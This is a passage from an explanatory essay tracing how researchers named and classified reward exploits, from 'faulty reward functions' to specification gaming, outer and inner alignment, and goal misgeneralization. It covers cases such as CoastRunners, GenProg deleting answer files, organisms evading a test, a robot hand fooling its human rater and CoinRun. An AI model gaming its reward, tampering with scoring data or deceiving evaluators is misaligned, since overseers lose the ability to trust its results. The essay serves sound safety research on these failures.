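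Reward gaming involves a fault in the measure, and reward tampering involves a fault in its implementation. Faults in the simulated world don't fit well under either. The score correctly recorded how fast the twitching swimmers moved, and they did not interfere with it, but the simulated physics was wrong. *Q\*bert* is also hard to classify, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why the game failed to advance. The mistake could be in how the game awards points or in how it changes levels.

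How to classify the other *Q\*bert* strategy depends on a disputed fact. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent loses a life when it jumps but earns enough points for an extra one by killing the enemy. That would make it reward gaming, much like circling the lagoon. Lehman and colleagues report that a known bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. If so, the agent is exploiting a programming mistake, although its behaviour on screen is the same.

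In their 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues use *reward tampering* more narrowly, to mean an agent manipulating the physical form of its objective, such as the computer that stores the reward function or the preferences of the user it serves. They discuss simulator bugs separately. This definition fits the swimmers better and excludes *Q\*bert*.

Krakovna had earlier noted that her list contained no real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents had too few actions available. The GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files came close. It could not write its own score, but it changed the data the scoring code used. The case also supports her explanation, since GenProg's candidates were ordinary programs that could delete files, while an Atari agent can only move a joystick.

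### Do simulator exploits matter outside simulators?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that these exploits matter for deployed systems, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. They describe the underlying problem as "a failure of abstraction", in which the designers relied on a simplified description of the world and the agent found a place where it was wrong. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They compare this to a traffic-control system whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes.

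Evolution on physical hardware offers a partial test. Thompson evolved connections on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. When Thompson switched off elements not connected to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because those elements had been affecting the circuit electromagnetically. He had wrongly assumed that disconnected parts do nothing, so designers can make false assumptions about hardware as well as simulators. Whether the circuit counts as an exploit depends on its purpose. It did what he asked, and Lehman and colleagues list it as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, but it would be a failure for anyone who needed the design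 to work on a second chip.

*Specification Gaming Examples* lists a clearer exploit. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which should generate its own regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

The argument also holds for software that other people wrote. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One student had evolved a neural network that learned to open with a move extremely far away. The other students' programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, so the network won by forfeit.

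The analogy fails in one respect, because no physical machine can draw energy from arithmetic errors as Sims's creatures did. A robot built to a twitching swimmer's design would stay roughly in place, and its builders would notice the failure. *Evolutionary robotics*, a reference page from the International Society for Artificial Life, calls the many unexpected differences between simulation and reality the "reality gap" and notes that they make evolved robots notoriously hard to transfer. An exploit of simulated physics therefore tends to stop working outside the simulator, while an exploit of a real program, sensor or rule keeps working. The traffic example, though hypothetical, belongs with the exploits of real programs.

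Trial and error is also less practical in the real world. Researchers use simulators because they can run many more generations than physical tests allow, and rare bugs turn up only over many trials. The hardware cases show that physical search can find false assumptions too, but there are too few of them to show how often it does.

### The carbon atoms

One story in the 2018 collection illustrates the dispute. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, which served as the fitness function. The algorithm achieved very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point.

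The irritated physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" The programmers replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists changed the model to rule out overlapping atoms, and the team ran the search again. It again found very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

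The programmers had a good point, since the algorithm had access to the laws of physics only through the model. But the physicists had tested that model, presumably on arrangements that carbon atoms might actually take, and it may have described those well. A model used to describe molecules doesn't need to give a sensible energy for atoms in the same place. The problem arose when the team used the model as the target for a search through every arrangement it could score, including physically impossible ones. Neither group made a clear mistake by the standards of its own work.

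The model was also both the simulated world and the measure, so the fault can't be assigned to one rather than the other. The designer-error reading is that more work could have closed the model's gaps, while the misaligned-optimization reading is that the search would have found another gap each time one was closed. The team patched the model only once, so we can't tell whether a third version would have been enough.

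### Selection without a goal

The physicists' question makes sense only if the algorithm could have known better. Lehman and colleagues often write as if it could, describing evolution as "outwitting" researchers and showing "creative mischief", though they also state that evolution lacks foresight and intention. Most of these cases involved nothing that could hold a goal. A toppling tower gets its score by being tall and, like the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example, was produced by a search but does not search for anything itself.

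This matters most for Ofria's organisms, because "playing dead" under test sounds like deception. No organism had to represent the test or want to survive it. Random mutation produced variants that stopped on certain inputs, and Ofria's system deleted faster-replicating variants that didn't stop. He meant the test to measure organisms, but because his system deleted them based on the results, it also selected for organisms that the test measured wrongly.

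Exploiting a flaw doesn't require a powerful optimizer. The method that reached nearly a million points in *Q\*bert* did badly at *Seaquest*, a submarine game, where the agent dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died because it never dealt with its falling oxygen.

So the optimizer in these cases is selection, together with the rules for copying and mutation. Selection can favour traits that the score doesn't reward. Lehman and colleagues give the example of *bloat*, in which evolved computer programs fill up with code that has no effect on what they do. Suppose two programs score equally well, and every child receives one random change. The first program has ten instructions, all of which matter. The second has the same ten plus ninety that do nothing. Every change to a child of the first program hits working code and usually does harm, while nine in ten children of the second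 are unaffected. The second program therefore leaves more high-scoring descendants, so the useless code accumulates even though the fitness function gives no points for it.

The programmers want better programs, but the junk code makes the population slow to run and slow to improve, since most changes no longer affect what a program does. Something similar happened when researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, expecting better results. The organisms evolved to stop mutating, which avoided harmful changes in the short run but prevented later improvement.

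Bloat is hard to explain as designer error, because no line of the fitness function is wrong. That explanation works only if the copying and mutation rules count as part of the specification. Bloat is also hard to explain as misaligned optimization, which describes optimizers as pursuing what their designers measure, because here selection favoured something nobody had measured. Lehman and colleagues report that the loss of mutation disappears when the algorithm isn't forced to favour short-term gains in fitness, so the fix in that case was to change the optimizer.

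## How the names for reward exploits changed, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 the title of OpenAI's post about the boat race named "faulty reward functions" as the problem. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues were calling the same behaviour "specification gaming". Because engineers write the reward functions and the agent does the gaming, a reader who saw only the titles would think the blame had moved from the engineers to the agent.

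The texts under those titles don't support this, because researchers in 2016 were already blaming the objective while describing the agent as a cheat, and they were still doing both in 2020. The relevant evidence in each document is the grammatical subject of the sentences about exploits, the cause the writers name, and the remedy they propose. The subject is the weakest evidence, because "the designer chose the wrong score" and "the agent gamed the score" can describe the same event. The named cause is stronger evidence. The remedy shows where the writers thought a change would help, though they may have preferred whatever was easiest to change.

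### Accidents and hacks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda six months before the boat post appeared. Its general word was *accident*, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when engineers "specify the wrong objective function", take too little care over the learning process or make other mistakes in building the system. The paper sorted accidents by the designer's situation. The designer may have written the wrong objective, may know the right one but find it impractical to check often, or may have the right objective and still get bad behaviour because the system has poor data or too simple a model.

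*Reward hacking* was one way to end up with the wrong objective. The function the designer writes down allows a clever, easy solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper's example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its vision or cover the messes with something it can't see through. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it might make more of them.

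Amodei and colleagues already described the agent as the one doing the hacking. They wrote that it has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function" and would like to exploit it in any way it can. But they also said that when an agent gets a huge reward through a programming error, the error is, from the agent's point of view, "not a bug, but simply how the environment works", and exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other.

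They then considered the view that bad objectives only reflect "failures in competence by individual designers", in which case the remedy is to choose better each time. They thought it more fruitful to look for general causes, and they described six:

- An agent often perceives its goal only through imperfect sensors.
- Complicated systems contain more bugs.
- A reward for something abstract may depend on a neural network that the agent can fool.
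- A measure that tracks the goal in ordinary conditions can come apart from it once an agent optimizes it hard (*Goodhart's law*). Cleaning normally uses up bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.
- An objective can reinforce itself, as when an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular still.
- Something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action might tamper with it.

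These are all conditions under which engineers have to write rewards, rather than lapses by an engineer or motives in the agent, and competent people would make mistakes under them too. This is a version of the designer-error reading that does not accuse designers of negligence. Amodei and colleagues argued for it from examples and did not count how many exploits came from carelessness. Booth and colleagues later provided better evidence by testing expert practitioners.

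Their ten proposed remedies target different parts of the system. Some strengthen the reward, for example by combining several measures, capping the total, or formally verifying the code. Others change what the agent can do or learn, by hiding how its reward is generated or by penalizing any plan to overwrite it. One makes the reward function an agent that looks for situations the trained system rates highly and a human rates low. Another is a *trip wire*, a weakness that engineers plant so that they can stop any agent that uses it. Amodei and colleagues noted the limits of several of these remedies. For instance, a cap on reward would not stop a robot from closing its eyes. They also expected exploits to become more common "as agents and environments increase in complexity", which is close to what the misaligned-optimization reading predicts.

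The boat post, which Amodei wrote with Clark after moving to OpenAI, has a similar mixture. It introduces the problem as one "where you misspecify your reward function", which makes the error the engineer's. But Clark and Amodei also write of subversion and call for goals that "can't be misinterpreted by our AI agents". "Misinterpreted" fits the boat badly, because the agent was never told the purpose of the game and was very good at raising the score it was given.

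Besides designing rewards more carefully, Clark and Amodei suggested having agents learn their objectives from people or from other games. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the course, or people could rate its attempts. It could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them. They pointed out that this last method could fail too, since an agent that had learned from racing games that driving off the road carries a small penalty might assume the same where much more was at stake.

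### Wrong rewards and weak learners

Leike and colleagues made a sharper distinction in 2017, using the hidden performance scores of their gridworlds. An environment poses a *specification problem* if its hidden score differs from the reward, and a *robustness problem* if the two are the same but the agent still does badly.

In one specification problem, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants by walking over them, and its reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent stands on the square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, so it gets the maximum reward while the plants dry out. In one robustness problem, the agent must reach a goal without falling into lava. After training, the experimenters shift the bridge across the lava by one square, and the policy the agent learned fails even though the reward was correct.

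Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. On the boat race, the tomato-watering task and two other specification problems, both learned to collect high reward but scored poorly on the hidden performance measure. In the lava world, where reaching the goal earns 50 points, A2C averaged −78.5 and Rainbow −72.5 after the bridge moved. They sometimes ran straight into the lava or bumped into one wall for the whole run.

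*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) called the tomato and boat exploits *reward gaming*, and its wording makes the agent sound at fault. The agent exploits a loophole "to get more reward than deserved", the boat "cheats" (the paper's own quotation marks), and the research question is how to build agents that do not "try to introduce or exploit errors in the reward function". Yet the paper's discussion of the results says the poor scores on the hidden performance function were "not the fault of the agents", because nobody had designed these algorithms with such problems in mind.

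Another passage shows that the grammatical subject of a sentence is weak evidence of who is being blamed. Its real example of a system that behaves well only under supervision is diesel cars that "behaved differently when they detected that their emissions were being measured". The cars are the subject of that clause, but readers would blame the manufacturers for the scandal.

Leike and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their tests were unfair to the agent, which can't see the score that counts. They kept the tests because real rewards will contain mistakes, and they wanted agents that follow the spirit of an objective instead of the letter. They also argued that specification problems should take priority over robustness problems. An agent that learns to avoid lava collects more reward, so it has an incentive to become more robust, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct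 the fault. This argument is sound as far as incentives go, but in the lava world the agent gets no further training after the bridge moves, so it can't learn to do better despite the incentive.

Their preferred remedy was *reward learning*, in which a system learns the reward from human demonstrations or feedback. They also described a method that lets an agent learn about the reward of states other than its current one. With several sources of information, the agent might discover that the tomatoes only look watered from under the bucket.

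### Loopholes and creativity

Unlike Leike and colleagues, who spoke of cheating, Lehman and colleagues spoke of *creativity*. They used a standard definition, which counts an invention as creative if it is original and effective. The definition doesn't require intention, so evolution can be creative, and calling an exploit creative gave the algorithm credit without implying that it had a motive. Part of their purpose was to persuade biologists that digital evolution invents things much as natural evolution does.

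Their other main term, *misspecified fitness functions*, implies an error by the experimenters. Lehman and colleagues explain that experimenters often overestimate how well their measure reflects the success they have in mind, and call this the mistake of confusing the map with the territory. They add that it is often simpler for evolution to exploit a loophole than to do what the experimenters wanted, and compare evolution to a lawyer who finds gaps in the law.

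One of their cases shows the difficulty with "effective". Gagné and his co-workers evolved a lens system that scored twice as well as the designs another optimization method had identified as probably the best. It was effective by the score and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, so it was useless for a camera. In another case, Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The layouts scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them.

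Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often leave out knowledge that experts take for granted. The experimenters therefore update the fitness function, forbid certain behaviours or fix the simulator, and they learn about unknown bugs in the process. Like Leike and colleagues, they contrast the letter of an objective with its spirit, but they expect people to specify objectives better, whereas Leike and colleagues hoped for agents that would try to find the intended objective.

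### A list of hacks

A more practical reason for a new name is that Krakovna's public list included both evolutionary and reinforcement-learning cases. "Reward hacking" doesn't cover evolutionary algorithms, which have a fitness function and no reward. Her April 2018 post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, describes the algorithm as finding a way "to game the specified objective", but attributes this to a poorly specified objective, and so to the designer. Its examples include agents "hacking the reward function" and evolutionary algorithms "gaming the fitness function".

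The list began with 30 entries, most of which Krakovna took from earlier collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan, Lehman and others. She put them in a common format, shortened some of the summaries and added a form so that anyone could submit a case. By December 2019 people had submitted 20 more through the form, and by April 2020 the list had around 60 entries. She estimated that the work had taken her about ten hours.

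She also limited the list to entries that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", though she conceded that the category was somewhat vague. This rule leaves out most of the damage that bad rewards do, so readers see only the specification failures that look cunning. It would exclude a boat that finished the race slowly because its reward was badly balanced, but include one that gets a very high score and never finishes.

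The list format has a similar effect. Lehman and colleagues describe Feldt's aircraft brakes in two paragraphs, including how the simulator came under suspicion. A row in the list has space for a title, a short description and some sources. A later copy describes the case in one sentence, with the evolved algorithm as the subject and "exploited" as the verb. It leaves out the engineer's part, probably because it wouldn't fit.

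Krakovna found the list useful for explaining to newcomers why AI safety is hard. People who hear of a single exploit tend to answer that one could just close that loophole. After seeing 50, they find it harder to believe that closing loopholes one at a time will be enough, or that each was obvious. Other readers told her that they used the entries in conversation as examples of things that had really happened, and one called them a "proof of concept" of something going wrong. When she posted *Specification gaming examples in AI* on another forum, a reader described the entries as "great (and terrifying)". This reader's favourite was an agent in a simulated world with monsters that shoot fireballs. The agent had learned to move in a way that, in some runs, kept the monsters from ever firing.

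She accepts that each exploit on her list comes from a loophole a designer left open, but she rejects the usual remedy of patching them. The number of entries is meant to show that patching won't scale, but the list doesn't record how attempts to patch the exploits turned out, which would help in judging that claim. Lehman and colleagues did record repairs, and they report that most of their experimenters got what they wanted after one or more corrections, though the physicists working with carbon atoms gave up.

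### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

By late 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers were also distinguishing between *ideal*, *design* and *revealed* specifications, a scheme that Rudner and Toner later explained to policymakers. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019) calls a gap between the ideal and design specifications a *design problem*, and a gap between the design and revealed specifications an *emergent problem*.

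For the boat, the ideal is to finish the race quickly and the design is the game's score. The boat's behaviour fits the aim of raising that score. Under this scheme, the failure is therefore a mismatch between what people wanted and the objective they set, rather than a fault in the learner.

Rudner and Toner use "revealed specification" for the behaviour itself, while the 2019 post uses it for the objective one could infer from that behaviour. Inferring the objective takes some guesswork, because many objectives fit the same behaviour, such as a path around a lagoon.

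The 2019 post splits the scheme further by adding a *model specification*, the best objective the designer could write in the chosen formal language, and an *implementation specification*, the code that runs. This gives four places where something can go wrong. In the table, the lap-time example is invented and the lava example comes from the gridworlds.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
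| Ideal to model | The formal language can't express everything the designer wants | A reward based only on the boat's current position can't favour beating the previous lap time |
| Model to design | The designer writes a worse objective than the language allows | The boat circles the lagoon |
| Design to implementation | The running code departs from the design, or the agent can alter it | An agent meant to deliver diamonds changes its reward function so that rocks count |
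| Implementation to revealed | The trained system doesn't do what the running code rewards | An agent runs into lava after the bridge moves |

Specification gaming and side effects both arise in the gap between model and design, and the post distinguishes them mathematically. Let $U^{*}$ be the true objective, $U$ the proxy, and $M^{*}$ the best behaviour under $U^{*}$. In specification gaming, $M^{*}$ is only a local maximum of $U$. Small departures from racing lower the score, but a very different behaviour, such as circling, scores higher. In a side-effect problem, $M^{*}$ is still a global maximum of $U$, but $U$ ignores something that matters, so worse behaviours score just as high. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may earn the same reward whether or not it breaks a vase.

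By this definition, the boat race that Leike and colleagues built to illustrate reward gaming is a side-effect problem, because its exploit earns only as much reward as the intended laps. The CoastRunners exploit does count as gaming, because the boat earned more by circling. Separating two such similar cases is probably a finer distinction than most users of the term need, and the later literature doesn't seem to have kept to it.

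Engineers outside machine learning recognised the problem. On a system safety mailing list, Rob (2018), in *AI and safety*, linked DeepMind's scheme to his colleague Matthew Squair's remark that with AI you get what you specify, which may not be what you want. Rob added that such discrepancies aren't restricted to machine learning, or even to software. Squair recalled a point he attributed to Nancy Leveson's book *Safeware*, that engineers should judge safety against what people want because "the specification can always be wrong". In that tradition, a faulty specification is an ordinary engineering hazard, and explaining it doesn't require an agent with its own aims.

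### The flip side of ingenuity

The title of DeepMind's 2020 post, *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, seems to allude to a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm collected the reward by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face was on top. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to forget, even though they are obvious once stated.

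Krakovna and colleagues look at such behaviour from two perspectives. For someone developing reinforcement-learning algorithms, an exploit is a good sign, as it was in OpenAI's benchmark. For someone who wants a stacked tower, or an agent that does what people intend in the world, it is a problem. They conclude that building such agents takes reward design as well as algorithm design, and they attribute specification gaming to reward design. The agent is not at fault from either perspective. If anything, this clears the agent of blame more plainly than in 2016, and the same paragraph describes the agent as "exploiting a loophole".

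Four of the nine people who wrote the 2020 post had also co-written *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They used the term "reward gaming" in 2017 and "specification gaming" in 2020. The new term is broader, as it was for Krakovna's list. It also covers training environments and mistaken assumptions about them, which makes designers responsible for more.

The post also places surprising solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and move 37 at the other. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal. Both solutions satisfied an objective in an unexpected way, but according to Krakovna and colleagues they differ in how correct the specification was. The rules of Go define winning, which is what people wanted from AlphaGo, whereas the height of one face in the Lego task was a poor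 measure of whether the system had built a tower.

Krakovna and colleagues write that exploits and ingenious solutions lie on a spectrum, with no "objective way to distinguish between them". This seems too strong for the ends of the spectrum, since anyone can see that the red block isn't on the blue one, but it holds better in the middle. Leike and colleagues had asked how an agent could tell that the bucket in the tomato garden was a trick and not an ingenious device, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. An agent that receives only the reward can't tell, because a bucket and a sprinkler would raise it by the same amount. The difference lies only in what the gardener wants. Whether a behaviour is an exploit therefore depends on the designers' purpose, and can't be determined even from a complete description of the agent and its score.

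The post's remedies go further than its diagnosis. Krakovna and colleagues discuss learning the reward from human feedback, but warn that this can also fail. In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging the video thought it had succeeded. They suggest correcting such cases with further feedback, but they also ask whether engineers could design agents that "correct for such false assumptions instead of gaming them". Such agents would make up for the designers' mistakes, as Leike and colleagues had hoped in 2017. Researchers can ask this of agents without blaming them for the exploits.

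From 2019, many writers on AI safety discussed the boat under the term *outer alignment*, the match between the training objective and what designers intend. The older names remained in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) labels the gridworld boat race "Reward Hacking", the 2016 term, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the whole set of gridworlds under that name.

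The two papers treat one of the other environments differently. In it, an agent on its way to some gold can drink a flask of whisky, which gives it 5 points and makes about 90% of its later moves random. In 2017 the 5 points also counted in the hidden score, so this was a robustness problem, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* still lists it as one. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* subtracts the 5 points from the hidden score, so the reward and the hidden score differ. By the 2017 definition, that makes it a specification problem, although the flask has the same effect on the agent in both versions.

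## Outer and inner alignment: where the boat race was placed after 2019

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *outer alignment* in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), mainly to contrast it with their own subject, *inner alignment*. Inner alignment is a problem that arises when training produces a system that does some optimizing itself.

### Two optimizers and two gaps

Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer*. It searches through possible networks for ones that do well by some criterion, the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. The network it finds might also search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to compare plans is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers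 choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to go with good results in training.

In their example, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that learned to reach red things would earn the same reward in training as one that learned to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it would walk past the doors.

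The names apply to two gaps:

- The *outer alignment problem* is to close the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective.
- The *inner alignment problem* is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

Strictly, then, only a system that searches can fail at inner alignment, and behaviour alone can't show whether a system searches. An observer can infer a *behavioural objective*, the goal a system appears to pursue, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

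They also give a rough model of when training would produce a network that searches. Suppose an environment contains $N$ situations that each call for different behaviour, and the training process has a total effort $P$ to spend. It can tune the network's responses directly, but must divide that effort among all $N$ situations. Or it can spend $f(x)$ on building a network that applies $x$ units of search to whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

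$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

For illustration, suppose each unit of search takes 50 units of training effort away from tuning. With only one situation ($N = 1$), that situation loses 50 units of tuning and gains 1 unit of search. With 1,000 situations, each loses 0.05 units of tuning and gains 1 unit of search. The model therefore favours search in varied environments. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Clark and Amodei's 2016 post describes a boat on one course, where the model would favour tuned habits over search.

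### Why the boat counts as an outer failure

The researchers wanted a boat that raced well, but the base objective was the return computed from the game's score, which rewarded hitting targets. In the lagoon, the boat could score well without racing well, so there was a gap between the intention and the base objective. The agent did very well by the base objective, outscoring human players. There is no evidence of a second gap, so this counts as an outer alignment failure.

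Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple rule that leads to the same result. Unintended behaviour scores highly on the reward if the reward is misspecified, but scores poorly on it in a new environment if the agent has learned the wrong goal from a good reward. They cite the boat post in their discussion of misspecified rewards.

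The 2016 post's title called the problem a faulty reward function, and the same case is now classed as a misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues describe outer alignment as holding "between the system and the humans outside of it", although the part of the system it concerns is an objective that people wrote or, in this case, adopted. The category requires only a score that did not measure racing, though a reader who hears that the boat was misaligned may picture an agent with aims of its own.

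The designer-error reading fits within outer misalignment unchanged. The category gives the misaligned-optimization reading a new term but no evidence, because a gap between score and intention doesn't imply that stronger agents will do worse. The one practical effect of the new vocabulary was to place the designers' mistake alongside inner misalignment, a kind of failure that they could not fix by correcting the reward. Researchers produced clear examples of inner misalignment in 2021.

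### A correct reward and an unintended goal

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers designed to test how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left, obstacles that kill it on contact, and a single coin at the far right that is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them.

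Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin at the right end, next to a wall, and gave them 10 points for reaching it. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal.

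Counting coins would have hidden most of the problem, since an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, training an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent collected the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent dying and getting stuck less often, and reports that it kept running to the right after passing the coin.

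The reward rule was the same in training and testing, and it rewarded only what the designers wanted. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often.

They also looked at what the agent had learned in place of "get the coin". Their training method uses two components, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to scenes at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. This could mean that the system had learned to go to the wall. To test this, they made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right while the critic valued the wall, so one system contained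 two different proxies for the coin.

Another of their experiments resembles the error Marklund and colleagues described, of treating a means as an end. An agent collected keys in a maze and earned reward only for opening chests with them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. In Marklund and colleagues' model, a person attaches reward to the means, whereas this agent learned to pursue the means even though only the end was rewarded.

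Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. In one case, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a system could achieve the intended goal in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The definition covers habits as well as plans, because it doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to search. That requirement made Hubinger and colleagues' inner alignment hard to check.

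In one case, taken from an existing project, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared its world with a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy. For comparison, they also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. They count that as a failure of capability. It led to a better score than following the wrong bot, because an agent that does nothing useful usually scores 0 or 1, while one that competently follows the wrong bot loses points throughout.

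Most of these experiments were built to produce the effect, and Shah and colleagues say they are therefore weak evidence of how common it is. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account, invites readers to submit further cases to a public spreadsheet. Krakovna already kept the list of specification gaming examples, so since 2022 there have been two lists, one for bad rewards and one for bad generalization, and anyone who submits a case has to decide which one it belongs on.

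### What the boat agent learned

Circling earned the boat a high score, but several different rules would have produced the same circles. The agent may have learned to raise the score, to hit targets, or just to keep turning in that part of the lagoon. During training, these rules were as hard to tell apart as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall in CoinRun.

To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters could freeze the trained policy and change the game so that the lagoon's targets stay visible but no longer score, while targets along the course still do. An agent that had learned to raise the score should leave the lagoon after some fruitless laps. This test works only if the agent can tell that the points have stopped, for instance from a counter on the screen. Without that information, it would keep circling regardless of what it had learned. Even a visible score may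 not be enough, since the agent that followed the bad guide received its past rewards as an input and still kept following it.

Moving the targets avoids the difficulty.

| Change to the game | Agent learned to raise the score | Agent learned to hit targets | Agent learned to circle in the lagoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lagoon's targets stop scoring | Leaves, if it can see the score | Keeps circling | Keeps circling |
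| The targets move to another part of the course | Goes after them, if it has learned that targets pay | Goes after them | Circles in an empty lagoon |

Clark and Amodei's post reports no test of either kind, and the limited evidence is mixed. Langosco and colleagues note that agents trained without much variety tend to memorize sequences of actions, which favours a local habit. But the boat kept crashing and catching fire, and it returned to its targets each time. A fixed sequence of button presses would probably have drifted off course, so the agent was probably reacting to something on the screen, perhaps the targets or the shoreline.

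If the boat kept circling in an empty lagoon, it would earn nothing under the reward function used in training. By Langosco and colleagues' rule, that is goal misgeneralization, yet the same network with the same weights is a case of misspecified reward in the original game. Their rule classifies behaviour in a particular environment, so one agent can belong in both categories. By Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition, a boat that circles merely out of habit has no mesa-objective, so it can't fail at inner alignment.

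The boat race is on the right list if the list records what happened in CoastRunners, but its inclusion is not evidence of what the agent would have done with a different map.

### Cases that fit both lists

The food and poison experiment in Lehman and colleagues' collection of evolutionary surprises is harder to classify. The fitness function was correct, but the evolved networks relied on the fixed alternation of food and poison and ignored the objects. CoinRun had the same problem with the coin's fixed position, and randomization solved it in both cases. The experiment predates the term "goal misgeneralization", but it fits Shah and colleagues' definition at least as well as it fits specification gaming.

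Which list CoinRun belongs on depends on what "specification" includes. In their 2020 article, Krakovna, Uesato and their co-authors included the training environment. By that definition, always putting the coin on the right is a fault in the specification, so CoinRun is a designer error. Krakovna and Uesato also co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization* in 2022, which limits the specification to the scoring function, and CoinRun's scoring function was correct. Under this narrower definition, the result of a faulty training environment counts as a failure to generalize instead of a designer error, even though the designers built the environment.

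In another of Shah and colleagues' own examples, an agent learns and acts in one continuous run, with no separate test environment. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it chops so poorly that getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Once it becomes competent, it cuts down every tree in most copies of the environment and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to leave enough standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out for good.

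They call this goal misgeneralization by treating everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data and the next moment as the test. The classification is consistent but somewhat strained, since one could as easily say that the agent hadn't finished learning. Unlike the coin example, this case resembles an exploit in that the agent's own growing skill created the situation in which its behaviour failed.

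Sometimes classifying a failure depends on records that outsiders don't have. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If raters had mostly rewarded informative answers to harmless questions, the model may have learned "be informative" and applied it too widely. But the raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one, which would make the reward itself wrong. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided after asking one of the people behind InstructGPT, who guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent.

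### Objections to the division

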